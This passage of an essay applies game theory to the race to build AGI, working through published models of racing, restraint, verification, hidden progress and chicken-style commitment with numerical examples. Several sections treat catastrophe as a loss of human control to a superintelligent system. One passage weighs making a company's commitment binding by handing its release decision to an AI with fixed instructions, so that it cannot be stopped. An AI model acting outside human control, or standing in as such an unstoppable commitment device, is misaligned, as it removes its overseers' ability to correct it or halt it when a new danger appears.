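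### Winning, losing and catastrophe

A common argument for racing is that restraint cannot work because AGI, unlike a nuclear weapon, offers no chance to retaliate. Hunter Ash, an opponent of the AI safety movement, argued in 2026 that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. On his account, a country that held back while its rival secretly built a working system would have lost. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 per cent.

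A philosophy teacher answered this argument in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong. The post models a choice between building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly every cognitive task) and not building it. If neither side builds, nothing happens and both get 0. Winning the race with a system that stays under control is worth W. Losing to a rival's controlled system is worth L, which is negative. With probability q the winner loses control of its system, and both sides get the catastrophe payoff D, which is also negative. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. This gives:

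- R = 0
- T = (1 − q)W + qD
- P = (1 − q)(W + L)/2 + qD
- S = (1 − q)L + qD

Write |D| for the size of the catastrophe without its minus sign. The offensive reason to race disappears when T falls below 0, which happens when q|D| is larger than (1 − q)W. Solving for q gives the point at which a prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt:

**q = W / (W + |D|)**

If catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 50 per cent, which is Ash's figure or close to it. If catastrophe is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent. The post treats a factor of 9 as conservative, because catastrophe means a complete loss of human control over the future and probably extinction. The lack of a threat of retaliation is not decisive in this model, because the technology itself can harm a country that builds it.

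L does not appear in the formula, so the post is right that the fear of losing can never turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But L does affect how confident a player in a stag hunt must be that the other will show restraint before doing the same, because P − S equals (1 − q)(W − L)/2. With q = 0.2 and |D| = 9W, the confidence threshold is 0.44 if L is −W, as the post assumes. If losing is three times as bad (L = −3W), the threshold rises to 0.62, and the risk-dominance test favors racing instead of restraint for slightly uncertain players.

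The threshold is also very high when the risk of catastrophe is only just large enough to make the game a stag hunt. With |D| = 9W and L = −W, a 12 per cent risk is enough, but each side then needs to be 81 per cent confident in the other. The threshold doesn't fall to one half until the risk is about 18 per cent, or 25 per cent if L is −3W. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the post also answers, wrote in 2024 that any arms control agreement would be unstable because each side would have an incentive to break out and would fear that others would do so. In a stag hunt, neither side has that incentive if it expects the other to comply, but the fear alone can still make an agreement unstable.

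### What if winning is worth more than catastrophe costs?

One reply to the post disputes the ratio of W to |D|. Catastrophe kills everyone now alive, but winning could let the winner shape the whole future according to their own values. Someone who weighed outcomes this way might put W above |D|. If W were twice |D|, the game would stay a prisoner's dilemma until the risk reached 67 per cent.

The same commenter doubts that real decision-makers do such sums, but adds that superintelligence might let an ageing leader live more or less indefinitely. Suppose such a leader cares only about their own remaining years, expects 30 more without superintelligence, and would gain another 300 by winning. Then W is 300, |D| is 30, and racing against a restrained rival is worthwhile at any risk below 91 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show how far a leader's payoffs can differ from those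 of their country or company. The post's author replied that government leaders mostly do not take longer lives into account, though the heads of AI companies might well do so. The commenter expected both groups to start considering longer lives at about the time they started taking extinction seriously.

This seems to be a strong objection to a permanent ban but a much weaker one to a delay. The model gives joint restraint a payoff of 0 because nobody ever builds. If restraint means going slower, as it does in the RAND model, the leader still has a chance at the extra 300 years, and the main downside is the risk of dying while waiting. If the slower path is also safer, a selfish leader might prefer it. A leader who expects to receive the same treatments whoever wins also has less reason to insist on coming first.

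When the risk is low, it matters whether losing is exactly as bad as winning is good. If L is only −W/2 and |D| is 9W, both sides prefer a joint race to joint restraint whenever q is below about 2.7 per cent, which makes the game a deadlock.

### A loser's system can be dangerous too

The post assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. Its author acknowledges in a comment that dropping this assumption can make restraint the dominant strategy throughout the upper range of risk. The size of that range depends on how dangerous the loser's system is.

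Suppose, as an extreme case, that each racer's system has an independent probability q of causing the catastrophe, whichever racer finishes first. A country facing a racing rival now adds to the danger by joining in. With L = −W and |D| = 9W, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma below a risk of 10 per cent, as before. It is a stag hunt only between 10 and about 11 per cent, and above that restraint is the dominant strategy. If L is −3W, the stag hunt extends to 25 per cent, because a country that fears losing more will join the race at higher levels of risk.

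This objection therefore supports restraint when the risk is high. A country could then hold back without trusting its rival. When q is below 10 per cent, the loser's system makes the joint race worse, but each side still has a reason to take part.

### The argument that racing defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, take a different route. They examine proposals for an American superintelligence project modelled on the Manhattan Project and accept two premises behind them. The first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if these premises are true, a race is extremely dangerous for the states in it:

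- **War.** A decisive advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, so a nuclear-armed rival could see the project as a threat to its existence and attack the data centres before it was finished. A rival that could steal the technology would have less need to attack, but then the project would not produce a lead.
- **Loss of control.** A system able to defeat the armies of great powers would be just as dangerous to its builders if it escaped their control. It would probably also have to improve very fast to outrun every other country's systems, which would leave little time to develop methods of control.
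- **Concentrated power.** The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country's institutions as over foreign armies. A project meant to protect liberal democracy could end it.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits them and a 2025 paper by Robin Young with shifting the debate away from the prisoner's dilemma.

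In the terms of the RAND model, Katzke and Futerman claim that c rises with A − B. Abraham and colleagues assume the two are independent, but list a link between them as a possible change to their model. For such a link to change the game, the harm has to grow faster than the first-mover advantage. If both double, g and c go from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

The argument depends more on the premise about survival. A state that wants only to survive already does so under joint restraint, so winning adds nothing and W is close to zero. Any risk of catastrophe then removes the offensive reason to race. This is a good reply to people who say that America must race purely in self-defence, but it is weaker against a state that also wants supremacy. Katzke and Futerman themselves quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calling on democracies to use AI to achieve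 "robust military superiority", and W would be above zero for a state that valued such superiority for its own sake.

A state that wants only to survive may still need a great deal of trust in its rival before it holds back. In one example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and is 90 per cent sure that it can control it. If it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which the United States considers as bad as extinction whether or not China keeps control. The United States builds, because the risk of the worst outcome is 10 per cent if it builds and 20 per cent if it doesn't. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent confident that China would too.

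That is hard to reconcile with Katzke and Futerman's later claim that verification could make cooperation possible even if it is far from perfect. They reason that the required confidence falls as the gap between joint restraint and a joint race widens, but this is not always true. In the LessWrong model with q = 0.2 and |D| = 9W, changing L from −W to −3W widens that gap from 1.8W to 2.6W, yet the confidence threshold rises. This is because the change hurts a country that restrains alone more than it hurts a country in a joint race.

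Their illustrative matrix is not much help either. As printed, it gives a state 10 for joint restraint, 1 for a joint race, 2 for restraining alone and 0 for racing alone, which would make restraint dominant. Swapping the last two numbers gives the stag hunt that the text describes, in which restraint is the better choice if a state is more than about 11 per cent confident that the other will also restrain itself. Their other example requires 90 per cent confidence.

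If the true figure is nearer 90 per cent, a great deal depends on inspection. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this problem would be less severe for superintelligence, because a project would need enormous data centres that other states could observe from outside, and it would be fairly separate from ordinary civilian uses of AI. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to use much less computing power.

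*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues the opposite, that a larger risk does not deter anyone if a catastrophe would hurt all players alike. The harm enters every player's payoff and so cancels out. A larger risk even widens what the paper calls the suicide region, in which rational players deploy a system at an expected loss.

In the RAND model, the shared harm cancels in P − S, because a country that expects its rival to race will suffer the harm anyway, but it does not cancel in T − R, because the country can avoid the harm by holding back. This reasoning therefore applies to a player who is sure that someone will deploy the system.

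### Does a race show that racing pays?

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, has argued for several years that the fact that companies and governments are competing to build AI doesn't show that they have good selfish reasons to do so. In Time in 2023 she wrote that one side in a classic arms race could at least get ahead and win, whereas the winner of an AI race might be the AI itself. In that case, rushing can be a losing move even for a selfish player.

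Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for draughts. They are playing chess, but any of them who wants a prize is making a mistake. Similarly, several cities could each race to haul a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies do the same, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers. The enemy's haste is a poor reason for a city to bring in a horse. Grace thinks it matters whether the situation rewards racing, because people use the supposed need to win to excuse risks to everyone else and to dismiss coordination as hopeless.

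She is right that behaviour does not reveal the game. But unlike her chess players, who are all mistaken, racers in a stag hunt who expect each other to race are not making a mistake. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms race if the market is large enough, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

Grace's 2023 article lists the facts that would decide which game an AI race is, and they correspond closely to the quantities in these models: how much going slower improves safety (c1), how much the danger rises when another party speeds up (c2 − c1), and whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster (B in the RAND model and L in the LessWrong one). She also asks how others will respond, which a game with a single simultaneous choice leaves out.

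Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, develop that last point. They agree that the case for racing amounts to a prisoner's dilemma, but argue that it understates the risks and overstates the private benefits. They also argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, the probability that a rival holds back depends on one's own choice, so the proof that racing is dominant no longer applies.

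Another of Grace's comparisons includes a factor the models leave out, a person's belief that he would race more carefully than his rival. A crowd stands on thin ice with riches on the far shore, and everyone could get there by walking carefully. One person reasons that the ice may break if he sprints, but that Bob might sprint too and would be less careful.

Suppose each side in the LessWrong model believes that its own system would have a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe and its rival's 40 per cent. With L = −W and |D| = 9W, the game is still a stag hunt, but the confidence threshold rises from 0.44 to 0.62. This belief raises the threshold as much as making defeat three times as bad would. Both sides can hold it at once, although at most one can be right.

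### When rivals disagree about the risk

All of these models need an estimate of the danger, and informed people disagree widely about it. In a survey that Grace described in Time, nearly half of more than 550 AI researchers put the chance of extremely bad effects from advanced AI, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more. If catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the LessWrong model changes from one game to the other at exactly 10 per cent.

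Rivals who disagree about the risk may face different games. Suppose |D| is 9W for both, and one side puts the risk at 5 per cent and the other at 20 per cent. The first side then has an offensive reason to race, which is enough to rule out joint restraint. The less worried side's estimate therefore matters most. If |D| were 99W, both estimates would be high enough for a stag hunt.

An honest adviser could help estimate the probability of losing control, which is a question of fact, however hard it is to answer. Good evidence that it was 20 per cent could move the less worried side from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, and good evidence that it was 3 per cent would move the more worried side the other way. But the ratio of |D| to W depends largely on what the principal wants. If a leader has thought through the consequences and still values victory as highly as survival, an honest adviser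 has to work with that ratio.

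## What changes when the race lasts for years and one side leads?

The models so far mostly treat the rivals as equals who decide once. In a real race one side is usually ahead, the contest takes years, and each side can speed up or slow down after seeing what the other does. Any of these can change which game the rivals are in, and therefore what an honest adviser should recommend.

### Why a close pursuer makes the leader less careful

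*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) gave AI races their first formal model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. A safety level of 0.7 means the winner's AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind who succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

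If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader always wins the race. It chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the second team would want to cut its own safety far enough to overtake. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, being slightly less careful has two effects for each team. It raises the team's chance of winning, by less when μ is larger, but it also makes disaster more likely if that team wins. With n teams, these effects balance at a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1. When there are more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by being careless.

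The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

More enmity raises the risk here, and more rivals and more information usually do too. But more rivals can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. More information can also lower the risk when μ and enmity are both low. For two teams with μ at 1 and e at 0.5, the risk is 56 per cent if each knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if each knows both.

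When teams benefit from cutting corners, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which each team chooses a level of safety rather than one of two options. All the teams would prefer full safety, but each would then cut its own safety to get ahead of the others. The model also uses a single number, e, to compare defeat with disaster. The two are equally bad when e is 1, and disaster is worse when e is lower.

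### The leader pauses and the laggard races

Edward Roussel and colleagues give defeat and disaster separate values in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026 that has not had peer review. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause, and four quantities determine what they do:

- **The capability gap**, which sets each state's chance of winning if both make the same choice.
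- **The winner's advantage**, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes all).
- **The cost of lost control**, measured against the value of a safe win. It falls on both states and can be greater than 1.
- **Technological uncertainty**, which makes a given lead less decisive.

A state that pauses is perfectly safe if it wins, while one that races gains speed but has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system if it wins.

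Depending on these quantities, the two states face one of four cases. In the first, roughly a harmony game, both pause. In the second, roughly a prisoner's dilemma, both race. In the third, roughly a stag hunt, both pausing and both racing are stable, so the states face a trust problem. In the fourth, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

To apply their formulas to an example, suppose the winner takes all, the harm from losing control is twice the value of a safe win, and uncertainty is 0.1, the lower of the two levels they illustrate. The leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice. The leader's payoff is listed first.

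| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| **Leader races** | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

The leader does better to pause whatever the laggard does, so its payoffs are those of a Harmony game. It is likely to win anyway, and racing would mostly make its victory riskier. The laggard does better to race whatever the leader does, so its payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. If the leader pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent, and the laggard loses little by making an unlikely victory riskier.

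None of the symmetric games fits this case, in which only the laggard races and the leader would pause even if it didn't know about the laggard's plans. In chicken, one side also races while the other holds back, but either side could be the one that races, each wants to be, and the side that holds back is yielding to a threat.

The leader's honest adviser should therefore recommend a pause, but warn the leader to expect a payoff of 0.51, not 0.88. The laggard's adviser should recommend racing. Both advisers are right, and better information about the rival would not change either recommendation.

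A bargain could get the laggard to pause. The leader would gain 0.37 from the pause, and the laggard would give up only 0.09. If the leader promised the laggard a share of the prize in return, just over a tenth would be enough, and the leader would still expect about 0.79. But the laggard would need a reason to believe that the leader would keep this promise after winning.

The paper's subtitle refers to a "moratorium", but the model describes careful development at a slower pace rather than a ban. In the formulas, when both states pause, one of them still wins, and the winner's superintelligence is always safe. The formulas also assume that somebody always builds superintelligence, although Roussel and colleagues describe technological uncertainty as doubt about whether anyone can.

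### Is 15 per cent the right risk?

Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent on surveys of researchers. They report that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, and that 38 to 51 per cent of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters on that scale. They also cite an older survey that put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent. Those numbers make 15 per cent a reasonable guess at the overall danger of advanced AI, but the figure in the model should be the danger a state adds by racing instead of pausing. Because the model sets the danger of pausing at zero, it counts the whole 15 per cent as danger added by racing.

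A bigger problem is that the appendix uses the same number to set both the danger of racing and the speed it adds, so raising the risk also makes racing faster. With two equal states and the example's settings, at a 15 per cent risk, a state will stop while its rival races only if losing control is at least 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. At a 30 per cent risk, this threshold rises to 21. Doubling the danger makes the state less willing to stop because its racing rival also becomes much faster. If the speed advantage stayed the same, the threshold would fall to 3.1.

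The boundaries between the four cases depend on this, but the cases themselves do not. A state's adviser would need separate estimates of how much danger rushing adds and how much time it saves.

The paper also leaves open which case describes the real world. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, presents the same model for general readers and says that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to benefit from racing.

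### When rivals can respond to each other

In both of these models, nobody can react. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change their speed at any moment, between 0 (a complete pause) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research or in the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed v between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, there is no danger. When it is above the threshold, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The chance of disaster per unit of time (the hazard) never falls, and may rise, as that firm gets further above the threshold.

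Each firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's, so both earn more if they advance together. Under restraint, which this model calls pacing, two firms level with the threshold move forward with it at speed v. A leader normally waits for the other firm to catch up before they continue together, but a leader too far above the threshold keeps racing.

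Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it really is. They find three regions:

| Effective hazard | Equilibria | Closest game |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − v)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing | Deadlock |
| Between the two cut-offs | Racing and pacing | Stag hunt |
| Above (1 − v)α | Pacing, but not racing everywhere | Harmony |

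The lower cut-off comes from comparing joint racing with joint pacing. When both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − v)(α − β), but they are exposed to the hazard. If the hazard is smaller than the extra growth, both firms earn more by racing. If α is 2, β is 1, v is 0.5 and firms discount future profits at a rate of 3, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. Joint pacing is then worth 0.40 to each firm, while joint racing is worth 0.43 at a constant hazard of 0.3 and 0.36 at a constant hazard of 0.8.

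The whole low-risk region is therefore a deadlock. No part of it is a prisoner's dilemma, because the cut-off is exactly the point at which the firms start to prefer joint pacing. Below it, either firm would do best to race and to refuse a treaty. The public's interests could be very different, because the only cost of disaster in the model is the firms' own lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that took some of society's losses into account would race in fewer cases.

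The upper cut-off depends on one firm having a lead. If two firms are level and one slows down while the other races, the danger grows just as fast as before. But a leading firm determines how far the frontier is from safety, so it can reduce the danger by waiting. Above the upper cut-off, it should wait even if its rival never stops racing, because avoiding the hazard until the rival catches up is worth more than the profit growth of (1 − v)α it gives up.

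In the middle region, the value of waiting depends on what the rival will do afterwards. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader is level with the threshold and its rival is slightly behind. If the rival will race forever, the leader does slightly better by racing at once, which gives it 0.345, than by waiting and then racing, which gives it 0.340. Waiting is better if the rival will pace once it has caught up. The leader's adviser therefore has to predict what the follower will do, as in a stag hunt.

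The middle region is not a prisoner's dilemma because a firm cannot race alone for long. Its rival sees the change immediately and can race too, so the payoff from racing alone shrinks to roughly that of a joint race, which both firms like less than pacing. Repeated contact can therefore make restraint stable without a court or a treaty.

In the model, the safety threshold advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, so waiting always makes them safer. This assumption favors restraint throughout. If safety researchers need access to more capable AI systems to make progress, a pause would achieve less than the model implies.

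### What hidden progress does

AI companies often have internal models that are more capable than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag between developing a model and deploying it. Rivals first see the model when it is deployed, which is also when it first affects profits and risk. A firm that starts racing in secret can build a lead during the lag, and it keeps that lead when its rival responds.

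If the hazard is constant and lies between the two cut-offs, pacing is stable only when the lag is short enough. For the numbers above, the longest such lag is 0.09 time units at a hazard of 0.6, 0.35 at 0.8 and 0.61 at 0.9. These units are abstract and do not translate into months. If the hazard is 0.8 and the lag is 1, secretly racing against a pacing rival is worth 0.43, joint pacing 0.40 and a joint race 0.36. Secrecy alone has turned the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Honest advisers who would have recommended pacing to two confident rivals must now recommend racing to both.

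Both firms would therefore benefit from a way to reveal internal progress earlier. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing an evaluator inside the company, such as one from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Earlier disclosure would not help below the lower cut-off, because the firms prefer to race anyway, and it is unnecessary above the upper one, because pacing is stable at any lag.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that information makes a race more dangerous. In their model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and then choose once, so knowing that a rival is close is a reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms instead learn whether their rival has sped up, and can respond. An inspection that confirmed a company's compliance without revealing exactly how far ahead it was might keep most of the benefit of knowing whether a rival has sped up and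 avoid the harm of knowing how capable it is.

But even information about conduct can backfire. In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that stopping is permanent, that each firm learns of its rival's stop only after a delay, and that the rival might be a type that never stops. The result depends on trust, meaning each firm's confidence that its rival is not that type. When trust is low, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. When trust is intermediate, they may stop at once or race to disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

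Faster detection makes it easier for each firm to wait until the other has stopped. At intermediate trust, a moderate improvement in monitoring can therefore destroy the equilibrium in which both stop early, because each firm's adviser now recommends letting the other stop first. If detection improves further, a firm that stops can rely on its rival to notice and follow, and early stopping becomes stable again. A moderate improvement in verification could thus be worse than none, though only if a firm that stops cannot easily restart. Where firms can resume at any time, as in the September model, faster detection never hurts.

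### Income before the finish

A long race also pays along the way, because companies sell products and governments use them before anyone reaches AGI. The repeated version of the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues adds these interim returns. In each round AGI arrives with probability a, and otherwise both countries collect a return that depends on their choices. With g for the gain from racing and c for the shared harm, as before, a country that sticks to one choice until AGI arrives will match its rival's restraint if

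**interim return from restraining together − interim return from racing alone > (g − c) × a/(1 − a)**

In Matrix 1, g − c is 1. If a is 10 per cent, restraint becomes stable once it earns 0.11 more per round than racing alone, perhaps because customers avoid rushed products. In Matrix 2, g − c is −1, and restraint stops being stable once racing alone earns 0.11 more per round than restraint, perhaps because early products capture the market. When AGI is far away, small differences in income can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt or the reverse. Countries that can detect racing may also threaten to respond by racing for ever. If AGI is unlikely in any given round, this threat can sustain restraint as long as joint restraint earns more per round than a joint race.

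Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) find a similar effect of time in *To regulate or not*. They simulate a population of developers who copy whichever strategy earns the most. Those who ignore safety work faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. At a 60 per cent risk of a setback, unsafe developers take over when the race is short and the final prize outweighs everything else, but developers who follow safety procedures take over when the race is long and most income comes along the way.

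For short races, Han and colleagues also identify a "dilemma zone" in which unsafe conduct spreads even though everyone would be better off safe. If cutting corners makes developers 1.5 times as fast, this zone runs from a 33 to a 78 per cent risk of a setback. If only the final prize counts, the game is a prisoner's dilemma up to 67 per cent and a stag hunt with a confidence threshold above one half from there to 78 per cent. Only in the stag hunt could developers reach the safe outcome by trusting each other. Below 33 per cent the game is a deadlock, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation there could do harm.

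### How the same rivals move from one game to another

The size of a lead is the clearest example. Return to the two states in the example from Roussel and colleagues, for whom lost control costs twice what a safe win is worth, and vary only the leader's chance of winning when both make the same choice:

- **50 to 58 per cent:** the states are in a stag hunt. At exact equality, each needs to be about 79 per cent confident in the other.
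- **58 to 85 per cent:** the laggard will race whatever happens, and the leader races in response, although both would prefer a joint pause.
- **Above 85 per cent:** the leader pauses and the laggard races.

By Roussel and colleagues' own formulas, the joint race is hardest to avoid when the leader has about a 79 per cent chance of winning, although they associate it with near-equality. A laggard at that point is far enough behind to gamble, but close enough to worry the leader. A state that helps its rival catch up, or that loses part of its lead to theft, could therefore make a joint pause easier or harder, depending on how far ahead it started. If the leader's chance of winning falls from 90 to 70 per cent, the leader is no longer willing to pause alone, whereas a fall from 70 to 55 per cent makes a joint pause stable.

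The approach of AGI can also change the game. Suppose that the countries in Matrix 1 earn 0.5 more per round from joint restraint than from racing alone. By RAND's formula, restraint is stable as long as the chance of AGI in each round is below one third. Above that, the final prize matters more than the income, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. The RAND model keeps this chance fixed. If it instead rises as the technology advances, and the countries foresee this, restraint could fail even earlier, because each would expect the other to break away near the end.

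Slower progress in safety research can make firms prefer to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model with a hazard of 0.8, pacing is possible if the threshold advances at 0.5. If it advances at only 0.1, pacing means almost standing still, the lower cut-off rises to 0.9, and both firms prefer to race. Firms can also wait too long to pause. Existing systems remain dangerous until safety catches up, so firms that pause far above the threshold lose growth while still facing the risk. At a hazard of 0.8 and a threshold speed of 0.5, two level firms will wait if safety can catch up within about 0.1 time units. If it would take longer, they keep racing, even though they would have chosen to pace at the threshold.

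## When is AI competition a game of chicken, and does honest advice favour looking reckless?

In a stag hunt, a player will do what it expects its rival to do, whereas in chicken it will hold back if it expects its rival to race and race if it expects restraint. This difference changes what an honest adviser should recommend and what impression the adviser should want its principal to give.

### When the second racer does more harm than it gains

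In the extended RAND model, the game is chicken if racing alone is worth the harm it causes but joining a race is not. This is possible only if the second racer adds more harm than the first one caused.

That excludes the danger people discuss most, in which one reckless developer loses control of a superintelligence and dooms everyone. A second reckless developer can't make that outcome worse, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

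Chicken fits better if the danger comes from a clash between rivals, for instance if two projects nearing completion would sabotage each other or bring their governments to war.

But the risk of war produces chicken only if one side's restraint would prevent the war, which means the restrained side would tolerate the other's lead. The attack on data centres that Katzke and Futerman fear could happen to a country racing alone. That risk lowers T, the payoff from racing alone, and so points towards the stag hunt they favour.

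### Truthful advice does not produce joint restraint

In Matrix 3 (T 7, R 6, S 3, P 2), both sides like the joint race least, but truthful advisers would not lead them to joint restraint if they choose only once. If A's adviser expects B to restrain, it has to recommend racing, and if it expects B to race, it has to recommend restraint. If both advisers recommended restraint, both would be giving bad advice. Correct forecasts can avert the joint race, but only because one side restrains while the other races.

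Two identical sides have no obvious way to settle which of them that will be. This leaves the equilibrium in which both choose at random, each restraining with probability

**(S − P) / ((T − R) + (S − P))**

In the mixed equilibrium of Matrix 3, each side restrains half the time. A worse collision makes both sides more careful. If P, the payoff when both race, fell from 2 to −6, each would restrain 90 per cent of the time, both would race in 1 per cent of cases instead of 25, and the average payoff would rise from 4.5 to 5.7. This is limited comfort because it assumes that both sides know how bad the collision would be.

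A shared mediator could do somewhat better. Suppose it picks one of three outcomes with equal probability (both restrain, only A races, or only B races) and privately tells each side what to do. If it tells A to restrain, A knows that B is equally likely to restrain or race. Either choice then gives A an expected payoff of 4.5, so A has no reason to disobey. If it tells A to race, A knows that B will restrain, so A does best by racing. Each side gets 5.33 on average. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. The mediator never lies, but it must not tell either side what it told the other. In Matrix 3, no scheme of this kind can produce joint restraint more than a third of the time, because a side told to restrain would then be confident enough of its rival's restraint to race.

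An enforced penalty would work better. A fine of more than 1 for racing would push T below 6 and make restraint dominant for both sides. The prisoner's dilemma of Matrix 1 needs a fine above 2 to achieve the same result.

Good advice to one side can therefore differ from what is best for both. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) test 15 AI models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, including 379 games of chicken. They count a choice as correct if it maximises the two players' total welfare, and the models averaged 77 per cent in chicken. They point out that the equilibrium in chicken does not maximise total welfare. A model could score well by showing restraint when an adviser who was loyal to one side and expected the other to yield would recommend racing.

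### Why an adviser might recommend looking reckless

If B has bound itself to race, A's honest adviser should tell A to yield and get 3 instead of 2, which leaves B with 7. Each side therefore wants to be the one that visibly cannot yield, like a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window while the other driver watches.

B can get A to yield without making A certain that B will race. In Matrix 3, A should yield if it thinks B is more likely than not to race. If a joint race were worth −96 instead of 2, A should yield even if it thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that B will race.

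Thomas Schelling and Daniel Ellsberg developed this logic for nuclear strategy, where carrying out a threat could destroy the side that made it. Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that many attributes of rationality are handicaps in some conflicts. He later gave the examples of an anarchist fanatic and of mental patients. Other people have to take them seriously when they threaten to harm themselves.

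*Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus, 2019) credits Ellsberg with the first and most complete version of the argument. In a 1959 lecture, "The Political Uses of Madness", Ellsberg described a blackmailer who threatens a destructive war and succeeds by being "convincingly mad". The blackmailer can seem unpredictable, so that the victim thinks him "at least 1% likely to do anything". He can also seem perfectly rational but have strange payoffs, such as not minding the harm war would do. In the terms used here, the unpredictable blackmailer raises the victim's estimate of the chance that he will race. The one with strange payoffs seems to have P above S, so that he would race whatever the victim did.

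Richard Nixon later gave the "Madman Theory" its name. According to his aide H. R. Haldeman, Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe he might do anything to end the war. Ellsberg did not think Nixon had got the idea from him. He wrote in his memoirs that he had never thought the approach advisable for an American leader, and he told McManus that he meant the lecture as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave.

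An honest adviser could still recommend looking reckless. It owes its principal the truth, and "your rival will probably yield if it thinks you are reckless" may be true. An adviser that was also honest with outsiders could not tell B that A would never slow down if it knew otherwise. But it could recommend a real commitment, such as a contract with heavy penalties for missing a release date, because B would then be right to believe that A was bound.

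A company could even commit itself by giving the release decision to an AI system with fixed instructions and telling its rivals. It would be delegating the decision in order to lose control of it. It would also be unable to stop if it discovered a new danger, so an honest adviser would have to weigh that risk too.

### When both sides receive the same advice

Suppose A and B can each make a binding commitment to race before they choose. If only one commits, the other yields. If both commit, they end up in the joint race. If neither does, they play Matrix 3 at random and get 4.5 each on average.

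| | B waits | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4.5, 4.5 | 3, 7 |
| **A commits** | 7, 3 | 2, 2 |

This is another game of chicken, in which waiting takes the place of restraint. If both sides again choose at random, each commits with probability 5/7. The chance that both race rises from 25 to 53 per cent, including the cases where neither commits but both race anyway, and the average payoff falls from 4.5 to 3.43. Each adviser has correctly described the value of commitment, but both principals would be better off if neither could commit.

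If the two sides committed in turn, they would avoid this collision, because the second would see the first's commitment and yield. But this rewards committing first, and it fails if the second side learns of the commitment too late.

A bluff also fails if B can see the advice. If A's adviser writes "look reckless, but give way if B doesn't", and B reads it, B will race. A leaked recommendation to race is more useful to A, but only if B believes A will follow it.

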